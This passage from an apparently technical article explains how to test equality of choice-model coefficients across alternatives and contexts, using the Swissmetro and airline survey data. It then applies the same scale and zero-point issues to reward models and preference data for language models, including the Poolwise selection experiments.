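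The constants for the car and Swissmetro also change sign. With all else equal, travellers seem to prefer these modes to the train under the common cost weight, but seem to prefer the train under separate weights. Maximum likelihood sets the constants so that each mode's predicted share matches its observed share. The steeper cost weight lowers the reward of a 50-franc train trip by a further 0.9, so the other two modes' constants must fall by roughly the same amount to keep the shares matched. EPFL cautions that constants in such a simple model can capture all sorts of effects, but anyone who read them under the untested restriction would still have identified the wrong mode as the favourite.

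Specialists have disagreed over this restriction. In *The acceptance of modal innovation*, Bierlaire, Axhausen and Abay (2001) reanalysed the survey with a single cost weight and noted that Abay's original 1999 analysis had not done so.

### Which of the weights differ

A joint rejection leaves open whether all three cost weights differ or one of them is the odd one out. To compare two weights, the analyst divides their difference by its standard error:

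$$t = \frac{\hat\beta_1 - \hat\beta_2}{\sqrt{\text{var}(\hat\beta_1) + \text{var}(\hat\beta_2) - 2\,\text{cov}(\hat\beta_1, \hat\beta_2)}}$$

An absolute value of $t$ above 1.96 rejects equality at the 5% level. The exercise gives standard errors but no covariances, so the test can only be approximate here. If the covariance is zero, the car and Swissmetro cost weights differ by 0.0014 with a standard error of 0.0014, and $t$ is about 1.0. It would reach 1.96 only if the correlation between the two estimates exceeded 0.81. In a similar model, Stathopoulos found correlations between 0.63 and 0.74 for the time weights. The car and Swissmetro may therefore share a cost weight. For the train and Swissmetro, $t$ is at least 7.7 whatever the correlation, so their cost weights differ.

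The finding for car and Swissmetro is fragile, though. Stathopoulos also reports a model with separate weights for both time and cost and a term for owners of the Swiss annual season ticket. Its cost weights are −0.00776 for the car and −0.0108 for Swissmetro. A correlation of just over 0.21 would be enough to reject their equality.

A test of one equality restriction can go wrong because the model imposes another. When all modes share a cost weight, Stathopoulos estimates time weights of −0.0112 for the car, −0.0116 for Swissmetro and −0.0156 for the train, and rejects a common time weight with a test statistic of 35.796. These estimates suggest that travellers dislike a minute on the train most. But when the cost weights can also differ, the train's time weight is −0.00866, the smallest of the three in magnitude. The likely reason is that longer train journeys cost more and the shared cost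 weight was too weak for the train, so the train's time weight included some of the effect of cost.

It is safer to start with separate weights for everything and then test which are equal. Bliemer gives this advice for alternatives with meaningful names in *Should I use equal or specific coefficients for the same attributes*, a reply on a forum for survey designers. A survey designed for separate weights can still support common ones later.

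Differences between people might also explain the train's cost weight, since season-ticket holders and older travellers may treat train fares differently. EPFL added both characteristics to the model, after dropping nine choices where the respondent's age was unknown. Travellers over 65 strongly favoured the train, and season-ticket holders favoured the train and Swissmetro over the car. The cost weights hardly changed, at −0.0268 for the train, −0.0104 for Swissmetro and −0.00936 for the car. However, the Swissmetro constant shrank to −0.135 ($t$ = −1.26), so age and season-ticket ownership largely explained the apparent preference for the train over Swissmetro.

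### Nine answers from each respondent

The chi-squared threshold assumes the choices are independent, and in this survey they are not. An output file from EPFL (2017) lists 752 individuals for the 6,768 choices, or nine choices each. Someone who dislikes trains for a reason the survey did not measure will tend to avoid them all nine times, so nine answers from one person contain less information than nine answers from nine people.

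Sribney, in *Likelihood-ratio test after survey/robust ML estimation*, advises against the likelihood-ratio test for such clustered data and recommends a Wald test. A Wald test needs only the fit with separate weights. It compares the estimated differences between weights with their covariance matrix, which the analyst can compute by treating each respondent's answers as a single block. The ordinary "robust" standard errors that software reports do not necessarily treat answers this way. Bierlaire's formula for them in *Tests* adds up contributions from single observations.

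The variance of a sum of nine correlated terms is at most nine times what it would be if the terms were independent. As a rough bound, then, repetition can inflate the likelihood-ratio statistic by at most a factor of nine if the model is otherwise right. The extreme case is everyone giving nine identical answers. Dividing by nine reduces the statistic for cost from 493.654 to 54.9, still far above the threshold of 5.991, so the rejection of a common cost weight stands. The statistic for time falls from 35.796 to 4.0, which is below the threshold. The evidence against a common time weight was already doubtful because of the cost restriction, and it could be an artefact of counting each person nine times.

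Each person's answers are closely related. The model in EPFL's output file gives each person a lasting taste for or against the car and the train, and its log-likelihood on the same choices is −3837.739, even though it leaves out headway. That improves on the generic model by almost 1,500, about six times the improvement from separate cost weights. But the model uses one cost weight for all modes, so it cannot show how much the cost weights would differ between modes in a model that allows for lasting tastes.

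Boeing's 2004 survey avoids the problem because each of the 3,609 respondents chose only once. They chose between a non-stop flight, one with a stop on the same airline, and one with a stop and a change of airline. Bierlaire fitted the 2,544 choices about leisure trips. An extra hour of travel lowered the reward by 0.341, 0.291 and 0.310 for the three kinds of flight, respectively. The statistic for testing whether these weights were equal was 1.728, well within the range expected by chance if they were, so a single weight of −0.301 was adequate for all three.

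### Labelled and unlabelled alternatives

Train and car are labelled alternatives because their names give the traveller information about the options. Many other surveys use unlabelled alternatives, such as "drug A" and "drug B", whose names indicate only their order on the page, a distinction drawn in *Handling unlabeled discrete choice data* (2015). Separate weights make little sense for unlabelled alternatives. *Stated Choice Experiments Book Chapter* (2021) gives them all the same utility function, assuming that the label does not affect the choice.

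Two anonymous responses to a prompt are unlabelled alternatives. Suppose the log-odds of picking the response in the first slot are

$$\alpha + \beta_1^\top z_1 - \beta_2^\top z_2$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the attributes of the responses in the first and second slots. If people don't care about the slots, swapping the two responses must reverse the sign of the log-odds. The log-odds for the two orders then add up to zero:

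$$2\alpha + (\beta_1 - \beta_2)^\top (z_1 + z_2) = 0$$

This can hold for every pair of responses only if $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta_1 = \beta_2$. The equal weights follow from the symmetry of the task, and the result holds whatever people prefer.

When $\alpha$ is not zero, people favour one slot regardless of which response is in it, which is called position bias. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the first of two equally good responses wins 60% of the time. If a developer always placed the stronger model's responses first, this bias would look like extra quality. Randomising the order leaves the bias in place but makes the slot unrelated to the attributes of the responses. With random order and a reward difference of 1, the better response wins 80% of the time from the first slot and 65% from the second. The average is 72%, compared with 73% without bias, so ignoring the slot causes very little error.

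People might also weigh an attribute differently by slot, perhaps because they read the first response more carefully. The analyst can check for both problems by adding a constant and the sums $z_1 + z_2$ to the usual attribute differences. The coefficient on each sum is half the difference between the two slots' weights. With $K$ attributes, the joint test has $K+1$ degrees of freedom, and a rejection indicates a problem with how people did the task.

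If the screen names the language model that wrote each response, the alternatives become labelled. A constant for each model can then capture differences such as greater trust in one developer, and the weights may differ too. In *Labeled versus unlabeled discrete choice experiments in health economics*, de Bekker-Grob, Hol and colleagues (2010) found that labels in a survey about colorectal cancer screening affected people's choices but reduced the attention they gave to the attributes. Weights estimated from named responses may therefore predict choices between anonymous ones poorly.

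### Testing weights across contexts

For pairs of anonymous responses, the restriction worth testing is that the weights are the same across contexts, such as medical questions and requests for stories. With $K$ attributes and $C$ contexts, the unrestricted model makes the log-odds of A against B in context $c$

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} (\beta_k + \gamma_{kc})(z_{Ak} - z_{Bk})$$

One context serves as the reference and has $\gamma_{k1} = 0$ for every attribute. Each remaining $\gamma_{kc}$, called an interaction, is the weight of attribute $k$ in context $c$ minus its weight in the reference context. In the earlier formula for medical questions, with stories as the reference, the interactions were 0.8 for accuracy and −0.6 for length. The hypothesis of common weights is that all $K(C-1)$ interactions are zero, so the test has $K(C-1)$ degrees of freedom.

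Fitting each group separately gives the same statistic without interactions. Bierlaire, in *Testing*, fits the same model to each group, adds up the log-likelihoods and compares the total with the log-likelihood of the pooled fit. Stathopoulos did this for four income groups in the Swissmetro data, including one for people with unknown incomes. The model had seven coefficients, so the separate fits used 28 parameters instead of 7. The log-likelihood rose from −5297.488 to −5031.51, which gives a statistic of 531.956 against a threshold of 32.67 for 21 degrees of freedom. Even a ninth of that statistic, 59.1, exceeds the threshold.

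However, six of those 21 restrictions concern the constants for car and train, so part of the result may only mean that people with higher incomes like cars more, regardless of time and cost. A test of the weights alone would let the constants differ between groups in both models, which leaves 15 degrees of freedom and a threshold of 25.0. Comparisons of anonymous responses to one prompt don't have this complication, because the prompt's zero point cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's.

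Trip purpose is another context, and Bierlaire fitted the leisure trips and other trips in the airline survey separately. An extra hour of travel lowered the reward by 0.303 on leisure trips and 0.300 on the others. An extra $100 of fare lowered it by 1.81 on leisure trips and 1.29 on the others, before an adjustment for income. The two samples contain different people, so the estimates have no covariance. The difference in the fare weights gives a $t$ of about 2.0, so one attribute can have a common weight across contexts while another does not.

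A joint test cannot distinguish these cases, as another of Bierlaire's examples shows. He imposed three restrictions on the leisure model at once: that legroom matters equally on non-stop and one-stop flights, that it matters equally to men and women, and that the effect of fare does not depend on income. The statistic was 24.096, against a threshold of 7.81. Based on his other fits, the two legroom restrictions account for 4.5 of this, which is below their threshold of 5.99, and the income restriction accounts for 19.6. The joint rejection is therefore not evidence against a common weight for legroom. After a joint rejection, the analyst should test each attribute separately, with a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction, which Sribney mentions as an option, divides the 5% level by that number.

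If every prompt in a preference dataset counts as a context and has only one comparison, there are more interactions than comparisons. The analyst therefore has to group the prompts, say into nine categories, which with five attributes gives 40 degrees of freedom and a threshold of 55.8. The grouping has to be done before looking at the choices, because picking categories whose choices differ biases the test toward rejecting equal coefficients. One person also often judges hundreds of pairs, and one prompt may supply several, in which case the right choice is a Wald test with standard errors that allow for both kinds of repetition.

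### What the test cannot settle

A test on a small sample can miss a large difference. Stathopoulos points out that, for a given sample size, making false rejections rarer makes missed differences more common, and that only more data reduces both. In the airline survey, the test did not reject equal weights for an hour on a non-stop flight and an hour on a one-stop flight with the same airline. But the estimated weights differ by 0.050, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.026 to 0.126, and the upper end is about two fifths of the common weight of 0.301. The analyst should therefore decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, and report the interval. If the interval includes differences that large, the data have not shown that the weights are equal, and the analyst needs to collect more.

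With enough data, the test has the opposite problem and rejects almost any exact equality, because the statistic grows in proportion to the number of choices. With a million comparisons, an average gain in log-likelihood of 0.0001 per comparison would give a statistic of 200, though it raises the typical probability of the observed choice by only a hundredth of one percent. In the Swissmetro data, the test rejected the restriction strongly, but dropping it only raised the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the traveller's actual choice from 45.6% to 47.3%. The restriction mattered there because it changed the estimated value of time.

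The remedy is to report such changes next to the statistic, along with both models' accuracy on choices that were not used to fit them. The Bayesian information criterion also helps because its penalty grows with the sample. The penalty for each parameter is the logarithm of the number of choices, and lower values of the criterion are better. Bierlaire (2025), in *Catalog for alternative specific coefficients*, applied it to 10,719 Swissmetro choices. The value was 16,936 with separate weights for time and cost and 17,377 with common weights, so separate weights improved the fit by more than the penalty for the extra parameters. The train's cost weight was again more than twice that of either other mode. A rejection does not settle whether an analyst should pool the data. Unequal noise across contexts can also cause a rejection, even when people trade off the attributes in the same way everywhere.

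Weights can differ between contexts merely because the attributes don't measure the same thing. If one context records twice the cost that people have in mind, its estimated weight will be half as large. In the Swissmetro survey, cost is defined in several ways. Bierlaire's description of the data gives the cost of driving as a flat 1.20 francs per kilometre and the Swissmetro fare as 1.2 times the rail fare. A driver who thinks only of petrol has a lower cost in mind than the one recorded. For season-ticket holders, the raw train cost is the price of the annual ticket, and values in that column run up to 5,040 francs. Bierlaire and colleagues set the cost to zero for these travellers, whereas Abay had converted the annual price to a daily one. Any of these choices affects the estimated weight on train cost.

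The analyst should define each attribute identically in every context and repeat the test under other reasonable definitions. For the accuracy of language-model responses, an identical definition means using one grading scheme, or having the graders from each context score some of the same responses so that their marks can be put on one scale. Sometimes there is no common weight to test. In Bliemer's example of a medical test, one option takes place at a private or public clinic and the other at home or in a pharmacy, so the two options share no level of "place".

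A curved effect can also make weights appear to differ between contexts. Stathopoulos rejected the assumption that every minute counts equally and fitted a curve under which each further minute matters less. On that curve, a minute added to an 87-minute trip (the Swissmetro average in the full dataset) counts about 38% more than a minute added to a 167-minute trip (the train average). Straight-line weights fitted separately to short and long trips would differ even though one function describes both. A hundred extra words may likewise matter more in a short answer than in a long essay. Allowing the attribute a curved effect in both models before testing removes this explanation.

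Omitting an attribute can also make equal weights look different across contexts. Suppose people give accuracy a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0 in every context. In medical answers, each extra hundred words comes with 0.3 more points of accuracy, while in stories it comes with none. An analyst who measures only length will estimate its weight at roughly 0.3 for medical answers and 0 for stories, and with a large sample will reject equality. In general, the estimated weight of a measured attribute is roughly its true weight plus the missing attribute's weight times how much the missing attribute rises with each unit of the measured one in that context.

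If the analyst can guess which attribute is missing, measuring it and adding it to the model solves this. Otherwise, it is better to control how the pairs are made. Bierlaire and colleagues describe how the Swissmetro survey used an experimental design to generate the times and costs that respondents saw, so that the two did not simply move together as they do on real trips. A developer could do something similar by editing responses to change only their length, then collecting comparisons of the edited and original versions under each kind of prompt.

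## Scale and zero point across contexts

A test can reject equal weights across contexts merely because people judge less carefully in one of them. A logit fit estimates each weight multiplied by the context's scale, so more noise shrinks every coefficient by the same factor. Distinguishing noise from a difference in taste is therefore possible with several coefficients but not with one.

### Noise and trade-offs

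Suppose people compare answers to legal questions in the morning and late at night, and also compare recipes. A separate fit for each context gives these weights:

| Context | Weight of accuracy | Weight of brevity | Units of brevity worth one unit of accuracy | Chance that the more accurate response wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal questions, morning | 2 | 1 | 2 | 73% |
| Legal questions, late at night | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 62% |
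| Recipes | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 27% |

The last column is for a response that is one unit more accurate and one unit less brief than its rival.

Suppose the fitted weights on accuracy and brevity are (2, 1) for legal answers judged in the morning, (1, 0.5) for legal answers judged late at night, and (1, 2) for recipes. For legal answers, people would give up two units of brevity for one of accuracy at either time of day. The late-night weights are half as large, which is what happens when the standard deviation of the noise doubles. For recipes, people would give up only half a unit of brevity for one of accuracy. A change in noise can't explain that difference, because no scale factor turns (2, 1) into (1, 2). An analyst who compared only the accuracy weights would wrongly conclude that people judging legal answers at night have the same preferences as people choosing recipes, and different preferences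 from people judging legal answers in the morning.

Ratios of weights avoid the problem because the scale cancels. In the airline survey, an hour of travel had almost the same weight on leisure trips as on other trips, but fare had more weight on leisure trips. A difference in noise alone cannot explain this pattern. The ratios imply that travellers would pay about $17 to save an hour on a leisure trip and about $23 on other trips.

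Ratios of attribute weights are the same for somebody who cares twice as much about every attribute and somebody with half the noise. This doesn't affect predictions of their choices, but it matters when adding up rewards across people.

### The Swait-Louviere test

In 1993, Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published a two-step test that separates differences in scale from differences in trade-offs. It adds an intermediate model to the separate and pooled fits of the ordinary likelihood-ratio test. In this proportional fit, the log-odds of A against B in context $c$ are

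$$\mu_c \sum_{k=1}^{K} \beta_k (z_{Ak} - z_{Bk})$$

where the weights $\beta_k$ are common to all contexts and each context has its own positive scale $\mu_c$. The analyst sets the scale of one context to 1 and estimates the others relative to it. With $K$ attributes and $C$ contexts, the separate fits use $KC$ parameters, the proportional fit $K + C - 1$, and the pooled fit $K$.

The analyst first tests whether the weights are proportional across contexts. The test statistic is twice the amount by which the log-likelihood of the separate fits exceeds that of the proportional fit, and it has $(K-1)(C-1)$ degrees of freedom. If the test rejects proportional weights, people trade off the attributes differently across contexts, so no single factor relates the contexts and the procedure stops. Otherwise, the analyst compares the proportional fit with the pooled fit to test whether the scales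 are equal. This second test has $C-1$ degrees of freedom.

The two statistics add up to the ordinary likelihood-ratio statistic, so the procedure splits a rejection of equal weights into a part due to trade-offs and a part due to noise. For five attributes and nine categories of prompt, the test of proportionality has 32 of the 40 degrees of freedom and a threshold of 46.2, and the test of equal scales has the other 8 and a threshold of 15.5. With only one attribute, the first step has nothing to test, because any two positive weights are proportional. A weight that changes sign between contexts counts against proportionality, because scales must be positive.

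The test requires enough choices in each context to estimate several weights. Davis, Burton and Kragt describe a similar model, the heteroscedastic conditional logit, for groups of people who share preferences but differ in the variance of their errors. Letting scale vary between individuals is harder. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* allows each consumer to have their own scale and weights, because some researchers had argued that much of the apparent variety in consumers' tastes came from scale alone. But once each person's weights can take any value, a separate scale for that person adds nothing, so how much variation is attributed to scale depends on how the analyst assumes weights and scales vary across people. Davis and colleagues cite a warning by Stephane Hess and John Rose that even a model with both kinds of variation may not separate the two.

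### Pooling stated and revealed choices

Economists often use the test to decide whether to combine choices people made in real life (revealed choices) with choices they made in a survey (stated choices). A survey can vary fares and journey times separately, which rarely happens on real trips, but hypothetical choices may be more or less noisy than real ones. Bradley and Daly (1994), in *Use of the logit scaling approach to test for rank-order and fatigue*, credit Ben-Akiva and Morikawa with the method of fitting a model to both kinds of data jointly, with a scale factor between them. As their title indicates, they applied it within surveys, to test whether noise changes as people move down a ranking or get tired.

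SurveyEngine's *RP/SP joint estimation in Apollo*, a guide from a survey company, works through an example in which 620 rail travellers each made one real choice and eight hypothetical ones. A test of whether the weights for the real and hypothetical choices are proportional gives a statistic of 4.2 with 3 degrees of freedom ($p$ = 0.24), so it does not reject the hypothesis that the trade-offs are the same. Treating each person's eight hypothetical answers as independent inflates the statistic, so correcting for the repetition would not lead to a rejection. However, 620 real choices may be too few to detect a moderate difference in trade-offs.

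SurveyEngine regards a relative scale close to 1 as ideal. Other values don't harm the trade-offs if the model includes the scale, but they do affect forecasts. If stated choices have twice the scale of revealed ones, a train chosen over a rival in 88% of hypothetical choices will be chosen in only 73% of real ones. A forecast should therefore use the scale of the revealed choices.

A test may also reject proportional weights because the data on real choices omit an attribute. For example, if more expensive trains are more comfortable and the data don't record comfort, fares will seem to matter less in real choices than in a survey that holds comfort fixed.

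### When the data can reveal a prompt's scale

Preference datasets for language models have thousands of prompts and often only one comparison for each. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, ask when such data can reveal how noisy the choices under one prompt are. In their model, the probability that response $y_1$ beats $y_2$ under prompt $x$ is

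$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)}{q(x)}\right)$$

where $q(x)$ is the amount of noise, the inverse of the scale. If a response wins 73% of the time, its reward may be higher by 1 with noise of 1, or by 3 with noise of 3.

Some datasets also record how strongly people prefer the winner. Khorasani and colleagues translate each grade of strength into a known margin $m$, measured in units of reward, and give each comparison a score of

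$$\frac{r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2) - m}{q(x)}$$

These scores determine the noise and the reward differences unless some assignment of one number to each response makes every margin equal the winner's number minus the loser's (their Theorem 4.1).

Suppose A beats B by a margin of 1 and B beats C by a margin of 1. If A beats C by a margin of 2, assigning 2, 1 and 0 to A, B and C reproduces all three margins, but the noise stays unknown. If A beats C by a margin of only 1, no three numbers can reproduce the margins. Adding the scores for A over B and B over C, then subtracting the score for A over C, cancels all the rewards and leaves $-1/q(x)$. A total of −0.5 would mean that the noise, $q(x)$, is 2.

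One comparison cannot identify the noise, since some pair of numbers always reproduces its margin. Most prompts in Khorasani and colleagues' training data have only one distinct pair of responses. The theorem also treats the scores as known, whereas people supply only a choice and a grade. The researchers therefore fit a single small network that predicts the noise from features of the prompt, with its output restricted to between 1/2 and 2. They do not claim that it recovers the true noise. It may pick up other errors in the auxiliary models used to fit it, and they prove that variation in response length alone can make the fitted noise differ between prompts.

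They use the noise estimates in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their best version won 68.0% and 65.3% of comparisons against ordinary DPO on two sets of prompts, with a reward model as judge. That version also added margins and corrected for length, so the result does not show how much the noise estimates contributed.

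### Why learned variances need anchors

The noise might also differ between responses to the same prompt, for example because people agree about a plain answer but not about a joke. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a model in which each response has a normally distributed reward with its own mean $r$ and standard deviation $s$. The probability that response 1 beats response 2 is then

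$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same factor leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and so does adding a constant to every mean. A reward model that reports a variance of 4 for some response therefore conveys nothing until something else fixes the units.

Fang and colleagues fix them with two anchors, which are labels recording whether a response exceeds a low threshold $t_1$ and a high threshold $t_2$. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of exceeding them, and $z_1 = \Phi^{-1}(p_1)$ and $z_2 = \Phi^{-1}(p_2)$, then

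$$s = \frac{t_2 - t_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = t_1 + s z_1$$

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. A response that exceeds the first 84% of the time and the second 50% of the time has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If it exceeds the first only 69% of the time, its mean is still 1 but its standard deviation is 2. The two thresholds give two equations for each response, which are enough to find its mean and standard deviation. Comparing two responses with each other gives only one equation for their two means and two standard deviations.

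Existing preference datasets rarely contain such labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them. They scored each response with an external reward model or a language-model judge and set the thresholds at two quantiles of the scores. The proof assumes that each label records whether a noisy human judgement passes a threshold, but these labels record whether a fixed score does. The estimated variance may partly reflect how hard the external score is to predict from the text, rather than how much people disagree.

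### When attention varies from pair to pair

A scale for each prompt still assumes that people examine every pair under that prompt with equal care. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, drops this assumption and writes the log-odds of $i$ against $j$ as

$$\ell_{ij} = d_{ij} + \lambda_{ij}(R_i - R_j)$$

Here $R$ is the reward people would assign after careful thought, $\lambda_{ij} \ge 0$ measures how much attention they pay to the pair $(i, j)$, and $d_{ij}$ is a default, such as a habit of picking the better-formatted response. A near-even split in people's choices could mean that the two responses are equally good, or that one contains a serious mistake few people notice.

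If attention and defaults can take any values, any reward function fits any data. Take arbitrary rewards $v$ and arbitrary multipliers, and set each default to

$$d_{ij} = \ell_{ij} - \lambda_{ij}(v_i - v_j)$$

Substituting this into the log-odds equation reproduces every choice probability exactly. For example, if A beats B 73% of the time, the log-odds are about 1. This is consistent with B being better by 5 if the multiplier is 0.2 and there is a default of 2 in favour of A, since 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 1. More comparisons of A and B would only measure the total more precisely.

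Even if we rule out defaults, setting $\lambda_{ij} = \ell_{ij}/(v_i - v_j)$ fits the data for any rewards that put the majority's choice first in each pair. The choices then show which of two responses is better but not by how much. The Swait-Louviere test avoids this problem because it allows only one multiplier per context and estimates it from many comparisons of measured attributes.

Xing gives an example in which uneven attention makes a standard fit rank responses incorrectly, even though the majority is right about every pair. Responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. People pay little attention except when they compare B with C, so A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. If people compare each pair 100 times, A wins 120 comparisons and B wins 128. Bradley-Terry ranks responses by total wins when every pair has the same number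 of comparisons, so it puts B above A.

People answering the same question can differ widely in scale. Xing reanalyses an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gap is known. The estimated weight on one step of that gap ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across participants. With a gap of one step, the lowest weight corresponds to choosing the better bar about 61% of the time, and the highest to about 94%. This is a sixfold difference in scale, though judging bars is not the same as judging prose.

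### Using response times to measure strength

In the same experiment, people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. Response times therefore contain information, missing from the choices, about how large a difference is. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trains reward models on this information. Because some annotators are faster than others, it divides the comparisons into groups, for example by annotator, and uses only the order of the times within each group. If one person answers a question about poems in 1.2 seconds and one about code in 2.3 seconds, the model learns a larger reward difference for the poems.

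The method treats each comparison as an item in a Plackett-Luce ranking and scores it by the winner's reward minus the loser's. It adds an item with a score of 0 at the bottom of the ranking, which pushes the model to give every winner a higher reward than its loser. When a group has only one comparison, this is the Bradley-Terry model. On three kinds of synthetic data with simulated response times, the method matched Bradley-Terry's performance with 61% to 83% of the data.

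ResponseRank can put reward differences for poems and code on a common scale, but it does not compare the quality of a poem with that of a program. Its extra item represents a reward difference of zero, so it does not set the zero point for any prompt's rewards. The method also needs timing data or another sign of preference strength, such as agreement between annotators. If it uses timing, faster answers within a group must indicate stronger preferences, which fails if some texts take longer to read.

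### Why comparisons leave the zero point open

The zero point is harder to recover than the scale because it has no effect at all on choices under one prompt. Let $c$ be any function of the prompt, and let $r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)$. For any set $S$ of responses to prompt $x$, the probability of choosing $y$ under the new reward is

$$\frac{e^{r(x,y) + c(x)}}{\sum_{y' \in S} e^{r(x,y') + c(x)}} = \frac{e^{c(x)}\, e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{c(x)} \sum_{y' \in S} e^{r(x,y')}} = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y' \in S} e^{r(x,y')}}$$

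which is the probability under the old reward. Bradley-Terry is the case with two responses, and a Plackett-Luce ranking is a product of such choices, so the result covers all three models. The two rewards have the same likelihood on any dataset of this kind, however large.

The same freedom appears in DPO. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, show that the reward implied by a trained language model is a constant times the log-ratio of a response's probability after training to its probability before, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The comparisons determine differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, but they do not determine that term. A larger log-ratio for a poem than for a program written in response to a different prompt is therefore not evidence that people would like the poem more.

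An attribute that is the same for both responses in a pair, such as the difficulty of the question, therefore gets no weight of its own, but its interaction with an attribute that differs between them can get one. For example, if a question has difficulty 3 and the responses are 200 and 500 words long, difficulty times length (in hundreds of words) is 6 for one response and 15 for the other. So the data can show that people tolerate longer answers to harder questions, but not whether they are less satisfied with answers to harder questions overall.

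### Poems compared only with poems

The comparisons form a graph, with a dot for each response and a line between any two responses that people have compared. The data determine the reward difference between two responses only if a chain of lines connects them, and the difference is then the sum of the log-odds along the chain. If people compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the graph has at least two separate groups of dots, and adding 100 to every reward in one group does not change the fit. When people compare only responses to the same prompt, a dataset with 10,000 prompts has at least 10,000 groups.

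If the noise is the same everywhere, comparing one poem with one program many times would connect two groups, but slowly. With 100 comparisons and an even split, the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.2. If the noise also differs, the two groups use different units. Let $p_i$ be the estimated reward of poem $i$ and $g_j$ that of program $j$, each from comparisons within its own group. The log-odds that people choose the poem over the program are then

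$$a p_i - b g_j + d$$

where $a$ and $b$ convert the units and $d$ accounts for the zero points. With three unknowns, the analyst needs at least three different poem-program pairs.

Computing rewards from attributes does not by itself make them comparable across groups. Even if length and accuracy have the same weights for poems and code, the reward is $\beta^\top z(x, y) + c(x)$, and $c(x)$ cancels in any comparison between two responses to the same prompt. A developer could make the rewards comparable by assuming that $c(x)$ is the same for every prompt, but these comparisons could not test that assumption.

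### Which uses need a shared zero point

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose judging missing information by the harm it could do in a particular use. The analyst finds the reward function that fits the feedback but makes the planned decision turn out worst. An unknown zero point does no harm when the choice is between two answers to the same prompt, because every candidate reward function gives the same difference between their rewards. When the choice is between a poem and a program, the possible harm is limited only by the range of plausible zero points.

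| Use | Needs a common scale | Needs a common zero point |
|---|---|---|
| Rank answers to one prompt | No | No |
| Find the prompts where one model improves most on another | Yes | No |
| Train a language model with a fixed penalty for change | Yes | No |
| Keep the highest-scoring responses across all prompts | Yes | Yes |
| Reject every response below a fixed score | Yes | Yes |

Reinforcement learning needs a common scale because of the penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Han and colleagues give the best policy as

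$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/k}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $k$ is the strength of the penalty. Adding $c(x)$ to the reward multiplies the right-hand side by the same number for every response, which cancels once the probabilities add up to 1. Doubling all the rewards under one prompt has the same effect as halving the penalty there. If annotators are noisy about poems, the estimated rewards for poems are too small relative to those for code, and training changes the model's poems too little.

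### The Poolwise experiments

Developers do select responses across prompts, for instance when they filter a large collection to get training data. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measures how well reward models do this. Its main test uses HelpSteer, a dataset of responses that people rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The test combines the four responses to each of 378 prompts into one pool, keeps the 30% with the highest reward scores, and calculates the mean human rating of the 454 kept. Random selection would give a mean of 2.83, and selecting by the human ratings themselves would give 3.73.

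The six main reward models achieved between 3.20 and 3.33. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then changed only the zero points. For each prompt, they generated twelve reference responses and subtracted their mean score from the scores of the four rated responses. This left the ranking within every prompt unchanged, but the selected responses were worse for all six models:

| Reward model | Training data | Share of selected responses replaced | Change in mean rating |
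|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Comparisons | 50% | −0.333 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Comparisons | 50% | −0.264 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | Comparisons | 38% | −0.148 |
| URM-8B | Ratings | 31% | −0.150 |
| ArmoRM-8B | Ratings | 28% | −0.128 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | Ratings | 23% | −0.066 |

It is surprising that models trained on comparisons had useful zero points, since the training objective does not determine them. This is probably because a neural network does not learn a separate zero point for each prompt. If it learns from most training prompts to give lower scores to responses that ignore the question, it will probably also give lower scores when every response to a prompt ignores the question. The models needed to see the prompt for this. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced it with a generic instruction, the correlation between a prompt's mean score and its mean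 human rating fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15.

These zero points were still far from ideal. Keeping a better number of responses from each prompt, without reordering them, could have raised the mean rating by a further 0.36 to 0.48. Also correcting the order within prompts would have added only another 0.035 to 0.055. Most of the shortfall therefore came from errors in comparing responses across prompts, which standard reward model benchmarks do not test.

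In another experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether training can improve the zero points. They trained small models on ratings of four responses to each of 5,239 prompts. Their loss function had one term for errors in the rating differences between responses to a prompt and another for the error in the prompt's mean rating. They trained some models with the correct means, some with means shuffled between prompts, and some without the mean term. On 1,123 new prompts, the larger models (1.7 billion parameters) trained with correct means selected responses rated 0.118 higher than those selected by models trained without the mean term, and 0.111 higher than those selected by models trained with shuffled means. The differences for the smaller models (0.6 billion parameters) were similar.

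Training without means gave slightly better rankings within prompts. The larger models trained this way ordered 76.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 75.3% for those trained on correct means. A developer who chose a reward model by its accuracy on pairs would therefore have picked the worse one for selecting data. The better one's advantage in selection was only about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, though, and in a preliminary test, training a language model on the better-selected data brought no benefit.

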